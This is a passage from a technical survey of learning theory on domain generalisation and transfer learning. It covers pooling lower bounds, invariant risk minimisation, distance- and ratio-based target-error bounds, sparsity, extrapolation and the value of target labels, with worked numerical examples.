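Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, offer a theoretical reason. They assume covariate shift and random domains, with m labelled examples from each of k sources, and measure a rule by its average error over new domains. For typical classes, pooling comes within an amount of order

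1/√(mk) + 1/√k

of the best rule in H. They then show that no method can improve on this rate for every problem of this kind. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, an earlier version of the same work, had proved only that pooling achieves it.

The proof of the lower bound combines two extreme cases. If all the domains are identical, the learner faces an ordinary problem with mk examples, which gives the term 1/√(mk). If each domain consists of a single labelled input repeated, the m examples from a domain provide no more information than one, so the learner effectively has k examples. A method designed without knowing which case applies has to handle both.

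The number of domains usually matters more than the number of examples. With 50 domains and 1,000 examples from each, the two terms are about 0.004 and 0.141 before constants. Quadrupling the examples per domain would reduce their sum by less than 2%, while quadrupling the number of domains would halve it.

Gouk and colleagues reach the same conclusion about pooling under two stronger assumptions. One is that no two domains differ by more than σ, measured by a distance from a broad family that includes the HΔH distance. Pooling then adds at most about σ to the ordinary sampling error, even with very few domains. This assumption could be realistic when hospitals serve different mixtures of the same groups. If one hospital's patients are split 60:40 between two groups and another's 50:50, and the groups are alike in both places, no rule's error can differ between the hospitals by more than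 0.1.

The other assumption is that the pointwise weight ratio between any two domains is above some fixed positive number, so they all contain the same inputs. Plenty of data from one domain is then enough if H can fit the training data, as with a single source, and the 1/√k term disappears. But pooling already achieves the best possible rate here too, so a special method can improve on it only a little.

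These results are compatible with an example in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* where pooling fails, because Gouk and colleagues judge rules by average error, whereas in the example a rule fails on a domain if its error there exceeds 0.3. One rule has error 0.3 on every domain. Another has error 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half. Pooling picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 0.25, but that rule fails on half of all new domains. A hospital in that half would have lower error with the first rule.

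The lower bounds also don't rule out better methods that use more knowledge of the problem. They apply to the hardest problems that each assumption allows and ignore constant factors, which can matter when k is small. Li and colleagues wrote that a method should count as better than pooling only if it converges faster or comes with a proof that its rules extrapolate to new domains. They expected such a proof to need causal assumptions and to apply only where those assumptions hold.

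### Looking for what stays the same

Pooling data from several sources discards evidence about which patterns are stable across them. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Background colour predicts the label very well in these photographs, but it fails for a cow on a beach. If some of the training photographs came from India, where more cows are on city streets, the learner could detect that the link between grass and cows varies while the shape of a cow does not.

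They reduce the idea to two yes-or-no features, which stand for the shape of a handwritten digit and the colour of its ink. Each feature is an imperfect guide to the label:

| Domain | Error if the rule follows colour | Error if the rule follows shape |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 10% | 25% |
| Source B | 20% | 25% |
| Target | 90% | 25% |

A model trained on the pooled sources relies on colour, which has a lower error than shape on both sources, and is wrong on 90% of the target examples. Comparing the sources gives a reason to doubt colour, because it is less reliable in B than in A, while shape is equally reliable in both.

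*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, turns this warning into a training rule. It looks for a representation of the inputs and a classifier that uses it, which together minimise the total loss on the sources, subject to the condition that the classifier is the best one for that representation in every source separately. Because the loss depends on the predicted probabilities and not just on the labels, colour fails this condition, as the right probability to attach to it is 90% in A and 80% in B. Shape passes because the right probability is 75% in both.

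*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) states the causal assumption behind this approach, which is that the mechanism producing the label from its direct causes is the same in every domain, while other aspects of the data may change. A rule that uses only the stable features will then keep working however the rest changes. Unlike pooling, this approach is designed for the worst new domain rather than the average one, so the lower bounds on average error do not by themselves rule out a benefit.

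IRM may not find the stable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed a model in which each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between domains. They gave the learner unlimited data from each source domain, so any failure would be due to the method rather than a shortage of examples.

Suppose the input is a linear function of these features and the learner uses a linear representation. If there are more source domains than environmental features, the solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features and has the best possible worst-case error. Otherwise, the solution relies on environmental features. Each source imposes one equation on the weights given to those features, so when there are at least as many weights as equations, some combination of the features generally looks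 equally reliable in every source. A combination of environmental features alone can even have a lower training loss than the best invariant rule. Fifty hospitals are thus enough for at most 49 environmental features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than there are domains available.

More flexible models make the problem worse. For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictor nearly minimises the penalised form of the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal invariant rule on the training domains, yet matches the pooled predictor on nearly all inputs in a domain far enough from them. If the environmental features are associated with the opposite label there, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that training will find this predictor, but a low value of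 the objective is no evidence that training has avoided it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on domains that barely overlap.

The version of IRM used in practice has a further weakness. Because the condition on the classifier is hard to enforce, this version instead adds a penalty whenever multiplying all the predictions by a constant would reduce the loss on some source. Kamath and colleagues changed the numbers in their example so that shape was wrong 10% of the time, while colour was wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two sources and again 90% in the target. With squared loss, the true invariant rule had a target loss of 0.18 and pooling had 0.28. The simplified condition that the penalty approximates gave 0.38, which is worse than not attempting invariance. All three rules output the same labels in this case, so they were equally accurate and differed only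 in confidence.

Even a method that isolated the stable features perfectly would need source domains that cover enough of those features' range. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, set out two assumptions under which invariance would be enough. The first is that no input is compatible with causes that imply different labels. The second, *causal support*, is that the source domains together include every value the causal features can take. If both hold, a rule that is optimal on all the sources and uses an invariant representation is optimal on every domain.

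The running example has a fixed mechanism but does not satisfy causal support, because the input is the causal feature and no source contains values between 1 and 2. Vuong and colleagues add that a learner with few source domains cannot verify the conditions that would guarantee success. They also warn that forcing a representation to look the same across a few domains can remove some of the causal information, so that no classifier built on it can be optimal in every domain.

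## Assumptions under which source labels suffice

Each impossibility proof above uses two problems that give the learner the same data but have opposite target labels. A theorem that guarantees a low target error must therefore assume something that excludes at least one problem in every such pair. Several theorems give such a guarantee without target labels, and some without target inputs either. They differ in how much they assume and in whether the learner could detect a false assumption from its data.

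### Source error, distance and joint error

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer, Crammer and Pereira, who proved it in 2006 and extended it with two co-authors in 2010. As Ben-David states it, every rule h in the hypothesis class H satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d(P, Q) + λ

where d(P, Q) is the HΔH distance between the input distributions and λ is the joint error.

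To prove the bound, let h* be the rule whose source and target errors add up to λ. When h mislabels a target input, either h* mislabels it too or the two rules disagree about it. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the probability, under Q, that the rules disagree. Replacing Q with P changes this probability by at most half the HΔH distance. Under P, the rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the probability that they disagree is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

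Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], target inputs are uniform on [0.1, 1.1], and one threshold labels both perfectly, so λ = 0. The probability of any interval differs by at most 0.1 between the two distributions, so any threshold that fits the source perfectly has a target error of at most 10%. A learner that chooses 1 when the true threshold is 1.1 has a target error of exactly 10%. In the running example, half the distance is 1, so the bound on target error is no better than 100%.

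The learner can estimate the source error from its labelled examples and the distance from unlabelled inputs. It can also detect a large λ if no rule in H fits the source, but it can't confirm that λ is small. In the alternating-points example, the two terms it can estimate add up to 0.001, yet the rule is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target.

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling functions, which is zero under covariate shift. It measures the distance between inputs by *total variation*, the largest difference in probability over all events, not just those that H can pick out. Covariate shift and a small total variation distance together are therefore enough. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the alternating points have a total variation distance of 1. But total variation is much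 harder to estimate when there are very many possible inputs, because the same input then rarely appears in both samples.

Both distances can also be large for reasons unrelated to the task. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in every target photograph, the HΔH distance can take its maximum value. The bound is then useless, even though a change in one pixel should not make a good classifier fail.

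### Ratios instead of differences

Under covariate shift, target error is at most the source error divided by the pointwise weight ratio, C, so the bound scales the source error instead of adding a term to it.

Suppose 2% of the patients at the source hospital and 20% of those at the target hospital are over 80, and that patients in each age group are alike at the two hospitals. The ratio is 0.1 for patients over 80 and about 1.2 for the rest, so C = 0.1. A rule that is wrong about every patient over 80 and right about the rest has a source error of 2% and a target error of 20%, the most the bound allows.

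To guarantee a target error of 5%, the learner needs a source error of 0.5%. For thresholds in the realisable case, this takes about 1,060 labelled examples, compared with 106 for a source error of 5%. If H can single out the patients over 80, half the HΔH distance is at least 0.18, so the additive bound cannot guarantee a target error of 5% with any amount of source data.

A pointwise ratio is zero if even one target input never occurs in the source. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version that considers only events with a target probability of at least ε. Suppose 3% of target patients have a condition that never occurs in the source, and the other 97% follow the source distribution. An event with a target probability of 5% must then include at least 2% from the shared part, so its source probability is at least 0.02/0.97, or about 2.1%. The ratio r at ε = 5% is therefore about 0.41, and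 any rule with a source error of at most 2% has a target error below 5%. In the realisable case, the learner needs on the order of d/(rε) examples, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with d/ε when source and target are the same. Neither version helps much if every rule in the class has a high source error, as in the problem of the hidden halves.

The learner can use unlabelled data to compare how common broad groups are, such as patients over 80, but it would need unrealistically large samples to check the ratio at every input. It also cannot check covariate shift without target labels, because neither the source data nor the new inputs will show whether the same test result means something different at the new hospital.

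### Labels that rarely change between neighbours

The hidden halves are hard because the source labels follow no pattern. One response is to assume that nearby inputs usually have the same label. The learner can then give each target input the label of the nearest source example.

A strict version of this assumption would require a gap between differently labelled inputs everywhere, which Ben-David calls unrealistically optimistic. The weaker version, *probabilistic Lipschitzness*, allows exceptions. When each input has a fixed label, the probability that a random input lies within 1/L of an input with the opposite label must be at most φ(L). The boundary between the labels must therefore run mostly through regions where few inputs occur.

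Ben-David gives a theorem from joint work with Urner and Shalev-Shwartz. It assumes covariate shift, inputs with D coordinates between 0 and 1, and a weight ratio of C over a suitable family of regions. With m labelled source examples, the nearest-neighbour rule satisfies, for every L,

expected target error ≤ 2 · opt + φ(L) + 4L · (√D / C) · m^(−1/(D+1))

where opt is the lowest target error that any rule can achieve. The first term is zero if every input has a fixed label. The second falls as L grows, because fewer inputs lie very close to the boundary. The third is the cost of having source examples that are some distance from the target inputs.

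When there are many coordinates, the exponent makes this term in the bound fall extremely slowly as source examples are added. Suppose each input has a fixed label, inputs with opposite labels are always at least 0.5 apart, and C = 1/2. With two coordinates, the bound reaches 10% at about 12 million source examples. With ten coordinates, it reaches 10% at about 6 × 10^29. A nearest-neighbour rule may do much better on a particular problem, but the theorem gives almost no practical assurance for data like photographs.

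Smoothness can be partly tested with source labels. If close neighbours in the source often have different labels, either the assumption is false or φ is too large to be useful. A positive weight ratio makes this test relevant to the target, because the source then has examples wherever the target does. The test can't detect label changes on a finer scale than the spacing between examples.

The nearest-neighbour rule needs no target inputs, but a hospital may want a rule of a particular form, such as a small decision tree that doctors can read. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner (2012), in *Domain adaptation*, prove that the same assumptions are then not always enough without data from the target, which can be unlabelled. The learner labels these target inputs using their nearest source neighbours, then trains the small tree on them, so that training favours accuracy where target inputs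 are common.

### Rules that use few features

The pixel example also shows why fitting the source perfectly isn't enough. A network might learn to classify photographs as cat or dog, or it might learn the same rule but swap the answer when the top-left pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training photographs, and Aaronson and colleagues note that a network can represent the second almost as easily as the first. On photographs with a yellow top-left pixel, the second rule is always wrong when the first is right.

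The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in 1946. In the version Aaronson and colleagues use, an object is *grue* if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far supports both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". The two rules disagree only about emeralds after that date, and no existing data include those.

Aaronson and colleagues answer with a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. They call a rule *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of an input's n features. Suppose each object has two features: the date, and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the second feature, so it is 1-sparse. The grue version also uses the date, so it isn't 1-sparse.

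Their theorem assumes that one k-sparse rule f in the class labels both source and target correctly. Let d be the VC dimension of the class when restricted to any k features. With high probability, every k-sparse rule in the class that fits the source examples has a target error of at most ε, provided that the number of examples is of order

(d + k log n) / ε

up to a factor of log(1/(δε)), and that the target meets a condition on its features. The source and target must have the same joint distribution over all the features that either the learned rule h or the true rule f uses. They may differ in any way on the others, even if this means that they have no inputs in common.

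The term k log n accounts for not knowing which k of the n features matter. There are at most n^k ways to choose them, and the logarithm of this number is k log n, so irrelevant features increase the term very little. For linear rules that use 10 features out of a million, the bound on the VC dimension is about 1,430, compared with a VC dimension of 1,000,001 for linear rules that may use all of them.

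The matching condition makes the guarantee hold on the target. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that h or f uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in source and target, h and f disagree equally often in both, so h has equal source and target error.

Matching on the features of f alone, or of h alone, would not be enough. In the pixel example, cats and dogs may be equally common in source and target, but the rule that swaps its answer also uses the pixel, which has changed. For the features of h, suppose every cow in the source stands on grass and every camel on sand, and the learner adopts a rule that uses only the background. If half the photographs in both source and target show grass and half show sand, the background feature has the same distribution in both. But the cows in the target may be on sand, in which case the condition fails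 because the joint distribution of background and shape has changed.

A user can therefore check only part of the condition. Unlabelled target inputs show whether the features in the learned rule have shifted, but the user doesn't know which features the true rule uses. The theorem also allows approximate matching. If the weight ratio over the relevant features is at least r for events with target probability at least ε, the learner needs about 1/r times as many examples. In the agnostic case with exact matching, target error is at most the lowest source error in the class plus λ plus ε, so the bound again includes the joint error.

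Sparsity also depends on the choice of features. Photographs don't come with a feature for "cat". If the features are pixels, the true rule may use thousands of them, and the rule that swaps its answer uses only one more. Goodman made a similar objection to simplicity in general. People whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" complicated, because they would need to mention a date to define it.

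Aaronson and colleagues accept that some features must be treated as basic and build this into their account, giving sight and hearing as examples of channels through which we perceive the world. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few linear combinations of features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference, but the VC dimension can then grow in proportion to n instead of log n. This extension does not solve Goodman's problem, because the translation between "green" and "grue" swaps two labels after a certain date, which is not a rotation.

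They tested the idea on 2024 US census data by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained linear classifiers on Californians and tested them on 58,797 Texans, varying a penalty that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the two classes' accuracies) over five random splits of the Californian data.

| Average number of features used, out of 711 | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
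|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The densest classifier is almost as accurate as any other in California but loses about ten percentage points in Texas, and this loss could not be predicted from the source data. However, a user who chose the classifier with the highest Californian accuracy would have picked the one with 449 features, which scored only 0.6 points below the best result in Texas.

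The size of the weights probably matters as well as the number of features. Between the two weakest penalties, accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%, while the average number of features barely changed, from 701 to 702. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association, because they could measure shifts only in single features and did not know which features the true rule used.

### Functions that continue beyond the data

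Under a sparsity assumption, the target can differ from the source on irrelevant features. It can differ on relevant features under another kind of assumption, which restricts the possible functions so much that a function's values on the source determine its values elsewhere.

In the simplest case, the correct output is a number that depends linearly on the input. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0,1] and target inputs are uniform on [1,2], as in the running example. Here, however, exact labels at any two distinct source inputs determine the line, and hence every target label. If the line is estimated imperfectly, its mean squared error on the target can be up to about 14 times that on the source. If the target inputs are uniform on [10,11] instead, the factor can be up to about 1,200, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance from the source.

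Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study a much richer class, the *additive* models. Each feature contributes to the output through an arbitrary function of its own, and the model adds up the contributions:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

One example is predicting lightning storms on the US east coast using data from the west coast. Both coasts have similar temperatures and amounts of rain, but in different combinations, because the west coast gets its rain in the cold season.

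Suppose an additive model gives a storm score of 1 to cold dry days, 4 to cold wet days and 3 to warm dry days. Rain adds 3 and warmth adds 2, so a warm wet day must score 6, even if the source contains no such days. If the source contained only cold wet days and warm dry days, the learner could not separate the effect of rain from the effect of cold.

Dong and Ma prove that this kind of extrapolation works for two discrete features if every value of each feature in the target also occurs in the source, and the source's combinations link all the values together. The second condition fails if the values split into groups that never mix, for example if cold occurs only with wet and warm only with dry.

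One result for continuous features assumes that each feature has the same distribution in source and target and that every pair of features has a joint normal distribution. With two features, the squared difference between any two additive models is then at most 2/(1 − |c|) times as large on the target as on the source, where c is the correlation between the features in the source. The factor is 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and 200 for a correlation of 0.99.

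In a simulation where the true function was additive, an additive network and an unrestricted one had almost the same loss on the source distribution (0.00100 and 0.00105). On the target distribution, the unrestricted network's loss was about ten times the additive network's (0.01235 against 0.00118).

The learner can check most of these conditions on the inputs using unlabelled data, but it can't fully check additivity. For example, if rain makes storms likely only on warm days, a source without warm, wet days contains no evidence of the interaction. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* depends on a similar additivity assumption.

 

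This 2025 paper proves that a learner can predict the effects of an unseen intervention that is a linear combination of interventions in the training data. For example, a learner could predict the joint effect of two drugs from data on each drug given separately. The proof requires each intervention to shift a hidden representation in proportion to the intervention's strength, so it would not cover two drugs that interact.

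### Where extrapolation breaks down

Neural networks are too flexible for guarantees of this kind. Dong and Ma prove that if the target puts any probability on inputs at some distance from the source, there is a two-layer network that outputs zero throughout the source and arbitrarily large values on part of the target. They construct it by placing a narrow bump around a point outside the source's support. Adding this network to one that is correct everywhere gives another network that fits the source perfectly and fails on the target.

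This result shows that such networks exist, but not that training would find them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that standard trained networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, quickly become linear along any straight path away from the origin. They can therefore learn to extrapolate a linear function if the training data are diverse enough, but they fail on most nonlinear ones. The training method's bias thus acts as another assumption, which helps only when the true function fits it.

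The problem remains even when the causes of the output are known. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) study models in which the output is a function of the inputs plus noise, and hidden variables may affect both inputs and output. The target distribution comes from an intervention that changes the inputs but not the causal function. They even assume that the source data determine this function exactly wherever source inputs occur.

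If the causal function can be any continuous function, and the interventions reach a whole region outside the range of the source data, no guarantee is possible. For every predictor and every number c, some causal model produces exactly the same source data but gives the predictor a worst-case squared error at least c above the best achievable. This is because a continuous function can match the data throughout their range and then rise or fall by any amount outside it.

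Christiansen and colleagues also show that, for a broad class of interventions, generalisation is possible if the function's values on the source determine it everywhere, as they do if it continues in a straight line beyond the source. They also bound the error under a weaker restriction, that the function's slope never exceeds K. If the interventions also break the link between the inputs and the hidden variables, a predictor that is correct on the source has a worst-case squared error at most 4K²g² above the best achievable, where g is the greatest distance from a target input to the source. With K = 1, the bound is 0.04 at a distance of 0.1 and 4 at a distance of 1.

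The source data can show that a proposed slope limit is too low if the function is steeper than the limit within the source, but they can't show that the function stays within the limit, or continues in a straight line, outside the source.

### Assumptions as information about the target

All these theorems replace target labels with assumptions, so one might claim that every assumption is information about the target in a form other than labels.

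Suppose two labellings of the target are compatible with both the assumption and all the data the learner has seen. As in the impossibility proofs, the learner's error rates under the two labellings add up to at least the fraction of target inputs on which the labellings differ. To guarantee an error of at most 5%, the assumption must therefore rule out enough labellings that no two of those left differ on more than 10% of target inputs.

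In some cases, we can count the target labels that an assumption replaces. In the running example, a guarantee of 5% requires an assumption that confines the threshold to an interval of length 0.1. A learner that halves the range with each query would need four target labels for the same guarantee. For the alternating points, assuming a small joint error replaces a single target label.

The reply is that a general preference for simple rules is not specific to any target. Someone can adopt it before knowing whether the classifier will be used in Texas or Ohio, and the sparsity theorem then covers every target that meets its condition. A label from Texas is evidence about Texas in particular, whereas confidence in sparse rules can come from how well they worked on many earlier problems, none of which involved the target.

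This reply is right about where the information can come from, but the guarantee still needs facts about the target. A preference for sparse rules determines which rule the learner chooses, but it does not make the true rule sparse or ensure that the relevant features have the same distribution in the target. If emeralds did turn blue in 2030, a learner that preferred "green" would be wrong from then on, however reasonable its preference had been.

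The claim is therefore correct if "information about the target" means anything that rules out possible target labellings, but wrong if it means that someone must have observed the target. The difference matters when an assumption is false, because a target label can reveal the mistake and source data often can't. For the alternating points, one randomly drawn target label would almost certainly show that a rule is wrong even though it fits the source perfectly.

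## What a random sample of target labels adds

A single target label can show that a rule is bad, but finding a good rule usually takes more labels. Suppose a learner has random samples of n_P labelled source examples and n_Q labelled target examples. The *minimax* error is the lowest target error that a learner can guarantee with these samples on every problem the assumptions allow.

In the running example, the learner has to locate the threshold t from the target labels alone. It can guess midway between the largest target input with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. With ten random target labels, its error averages about 5%.

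Results in this area usually allow for noisy labels. Two patients with identical records can have different diagnoses, and then no rule is perfect. A rule is therefore judged by its *excess* target error, the amount by which its target error exceeds the smallest in the class H. Noise increases the number of examples a learner needs. To reject a rule that errs 1% of the time in favour of a perfect one, the learner needs to see one mistake, which takes about 100 examples. To tell an error rate of 41% from one of 40%, it needs on the order of 10,000.

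### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, summarise the relation between source and target in one number. The *transfer exponent* is the smallest ρ for which, with some constant C, every rule in H satisfies

(excess target error)^ρ ≤ C · (excess source error)

If C = 1 and a rule has an excess source error of 1%, its excess target error is at most 1% when ρ = 1, 10% when ρ = 2 and about 32% when ρ = 4. In the running example ρ is infinite, because a threshold can fit the source perfectly and still have a large target error.

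The exponent depends on errors, not on how similar the inputs look. Suppose H contains the lines through a centre point, the source inputs lie on a small circle around that point, and the target inputs lie on a larger one. Each line gives the same label to all points in the same direction from the centre, so its error is the same on both circles. Here ρ = 1 and C = 1, although no target input occurs in the source and the pointwise weight ratio is 0.

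The exponent can also be small when the HΔH distance is large. For example, if source inputs are uniform on [0,2], target inputs are uniform on [0,1] and the true threshold is 0.5, then every threshold's target error is at most twice its source error. So ρ = 1 and C = 2, and source data alone can make the target error arbitrarily low. But half the HΔH distance is 0.5, so the additive bound on target error is never below 50%.

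Transfer can be easier in one direction than in the other, which a symmetric distance between the distributions cannot capture. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the inputs at hospital A are uniform on [−1,1]. Hospital B has the same distribution below 0, but above 0 its density at x is x, so it sees few patients just above the threshold. A rule with its threshold at 0.1 mislabels 5% of A's patients and 0.5% of B's. Moving the threshold to 0.01 reduces these figures to 0.5% and 0.005%. To cut the error at A tenfold, a learner with data from B has to cut its error at B a hundredfold, so ρ = 2 from B to A. From A to B, ρ = 1, because no threshold has a higher error at B than at A.

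Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe "super-transfer", where ρ is below 1 and a source example is more useful than a target example. This can happen when source inputs cluster around the boundary between the labels.

### The better of the two samples

For any class with a VC dimension d of at least 9, and any ρ ≥ 1, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a lower bound on what a learner can achieve. When the labels may be as noisy as possible, it is of order

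min{ (d/n_P)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/n_Q)^(1/2) }

For every learner, some pair of distributions with this exponent makes the excess target error exceed a constant multiple of the bound with probability at least about 2%. If the labels have very little noise, the exponent approaches 1/ρ in the source term (the one with n_P) and 1 in the target term (the one with n_Q).

Suppose d = 10, ρ = 2 and n_P = 100,000, ignoring constants. The source term is (10/100,000)^(1/4) = 0.1. The target term is √(10/n_Q), so the learner needs about 1,000 target labels to match the source term. With 500 target labels, the target term is 0.14 and the bound stays at 0.1. With 4,000, the bound falls to 0.05.

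The table gives the number of labels that each sample would need on its own, for the same d and ρ.

| Excess target error | Source labels alone | Target labels alone | Source labels per target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1,600,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

When ρ is above 1, the number of source labels needed to replace one target label therefore rises with the accuracy required of the rule.

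Since the bound is a minimum, a learner that knew ρ and the noise levels could train on the better sample alone and lose only a constant factor. In the noisy case, the source sample supplies evidence of roughly n_P · ε^(2ρ) about a difference of ε in target error, the target sample supplies n_Q · ε², and the learner needs a total of about d. The loss is small because adding the smaller amount to the larger can at most double it. With 100,000 source labels and 1,000 target labels, where the two samples are equally good, using both reduces the error from 0.1 to about 0.08 by this calculation.

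The bound also helps a developer decide which labels to buy. If a source label costs $1 and a target label $200, reaching an excess error of 0.1 costs $100,000 with source labels and $200,000 with target labels. Reaching 0.05 costs $1.6 million with source labels and $800,000 with target labels. A developer who doesn't know ρ can't work out these figures in advance. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that spends equally on both samples, doubles the spending each round and stops when either sample is good enough. The source sample passes if all the rules that remain plausible given its labels agree on nearly all of a large set of unlabelled target inputs. The procedure's total cost is within constant and logarithmic factors of the cheaper plan's, provided that the best rule for the source is also best for the target.

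### Choosing without knowing the exponent

The learner can choose between the source and target samples by training one rule on each and comparing the two on held-back target labels. With n held-back labels, this comparison is accurate only to about 1/√n. With 100 labels, the learner may therefore choose a target-trained rule with an excess error of 0.1 over a source-trained rule with an excess error of 0.001.

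Hanneke and Kpotufe instead use the target labels to eliminate rules. Their learner finds the rule in H with the fewest errors on the target sample, then keeps every rule whose additional errors on that sample could be due to chance. Of these, it picks the one with the fewest source errors.

The final choice has an excess target error of about the target term or less, because every surviving rule does. If the best rule on the source is also best on the target, it very probably survives. The final choice is then nearly optimal on the source, so the transfer exponent bounds its excess target error by about the source term. The learner thus achieves the smaller of the two terms, up to logarithmic factors, without estimating ρ.

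If the best source rule does badly on the target, the target term still bounds the error, so misleading source data do little harm. If that rule is only slightly worse on the target, a variant of the method guarantees a bound equal to either the target term or the sum of the source term and the rule's excess target error, whichever is smaller. When this excess is 0.03, even unlimited source data can't bring that sum below 0.03. In the noisy case with d = 10, about 11,000 target labels would give the same bound without any source data.

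### When the samples complement each other

The claim that one sample can be ignored applies to the worst pair of distributions with a given exponent. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, show that some pairs are much easier. In the cows and camels example, suppose a shape rule and a background rule do equally well on the source, but the background rule fails on the target. Source data cannot distinguish the two rules, so the source term is useless. With d = 10 and 200 noisy target labels, the target term is 0.22. But those 200 labels may be plenty to reject a rule that is wrong on half the target, and 100,000 source labels can then refine the shape rule to an excess error of about 0.01, which neither sample could achieve alone.

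They call this *strong transfer* and use *weak transfer* for the case where the better sample determines the rate. To tell the two apart, they compare the worst target error among rules that do well on the source with the worst among rules that do well on both. Transfer can be strong in problems with spurious features. Problems with a convex loss and a convex class, such as ordinary linear regression, always have weak transfer by this criterion.

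The criterion covers only overall errors, but finer analyses of regression show gains from combining samples. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) identifies an "acceleration" regime in which the best rate depends on both sample sizes, and another in which it is the better of two separate rates. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for linear models whose inputs vary a lot in a few directions and progressively less in the rest. For some parameter ranges, using both datasets gives a strictly faster rate than using either alone.

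Several common methods fall short of the gains that theory allows. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that pooling the two samples can be suboptimal in both regimes when labels are noisy. Methods similar to fine-tuning, which train on the source and then adjust on the target, are optimal under weak transfer if the two distributions share a best rule, but otherwise they can do worse than using the target sample alone. The 2019 elimination method also does not always get the full benefit of strong transfer. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that is nearly optimal in both regimes, though they describe it as mostly theoretical.

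### A few target labels and many sources

Dwork and colleagues ask whether some labelled target examples would reduce the number of source examples needed in their setting with k sources, where the benchmark is the worst rule that survives the source data. In the earlier example of fifty hospitals with d = 100, the hardest classes required about 200,000 source examples when no records from the new hospital were labelled.

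In the worst case they don't, until there are enough of them to make the sources unnecessary. The source requirement stays the same, up to a constant factor, unless the number of target labels is at least of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Ordinary learning from target labels alone also succeeds at a sample size of this order. For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 10,000 labels, but the theorem does not specify the constant, so the change could come with far fewer. If the surviving rules make no errors on the target, ε replaces ε² and the figure is about 1,000.

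The proof again uses one good feature hidden among a vast number of others. On the target, the good feature matches the label only slightly more often than chance (54% of the time when ε = 0.01, compared with 50% for each of the others), so one target label provides very little information about which feature is good. If the target sample provides less than half the information needed to identify the good feature, each source still has to provide the other half for the features that only that source can rule out.

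Under this theorem, as under the lower bound of Hanneke and Kpotufe, a learner needs enough data of one kind or enough of the other. Hanneke and Kpotufe have one source, measure its relation to the target by ρ, and compare the learner with the best rule in the class. Dwork and colleagues instead have many sources, assume no relation between them and the target, and compare the learner with the worst survivor.

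That benchmark limits what their theorem implies about small target samples. In the running example, the worst surviving threshold has a target error of at least 50%, but ten target labels reduce the learner's error to about 5%. The theorem allows this because it concerns what a learner needs to match the benchmark, not how far target labels can reduce its error below the benchmark. The theorem also describes only the hardest classes. In the photograph example, a small target sample helps because the learner has to distinguish only two kinds of rule.

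With many sources, a learner must also decide which ones to use. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, study this problem under the seemingly generous assumption that all sources and the target share the same best rule. A learner that knew the order of the sources' transfer exponents could pool the most relevant sources and ignore the rest. With enough sources, it could reach any desired accuracy even if each supplied only a few labels.

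Without the ranking, this can be impossible. In the noisiest case, for any fixed number of labels per source, no learner can guarantee an excess error below the order of 1/√n_Q once there are enough sources. Target labels alone achieve this rate, so the sources don't improve the guarantee. In the hard cases, sources with large exponents vastly outnumber the useful ones, and their small samples favour the wrong rule but look just like samples from useful sources.

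The result depends on labels being noisy and useful sources being rare. If labels have little noise, simple pooling is nearly optimal. A learner can also adapt if some fixed fraction of the sources, however small, is close to the target. A rough ranking of the sources by relevance may also be available, for example when they are successive years of records from one hospital and recent years are more relevant.

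### Known kinds of change

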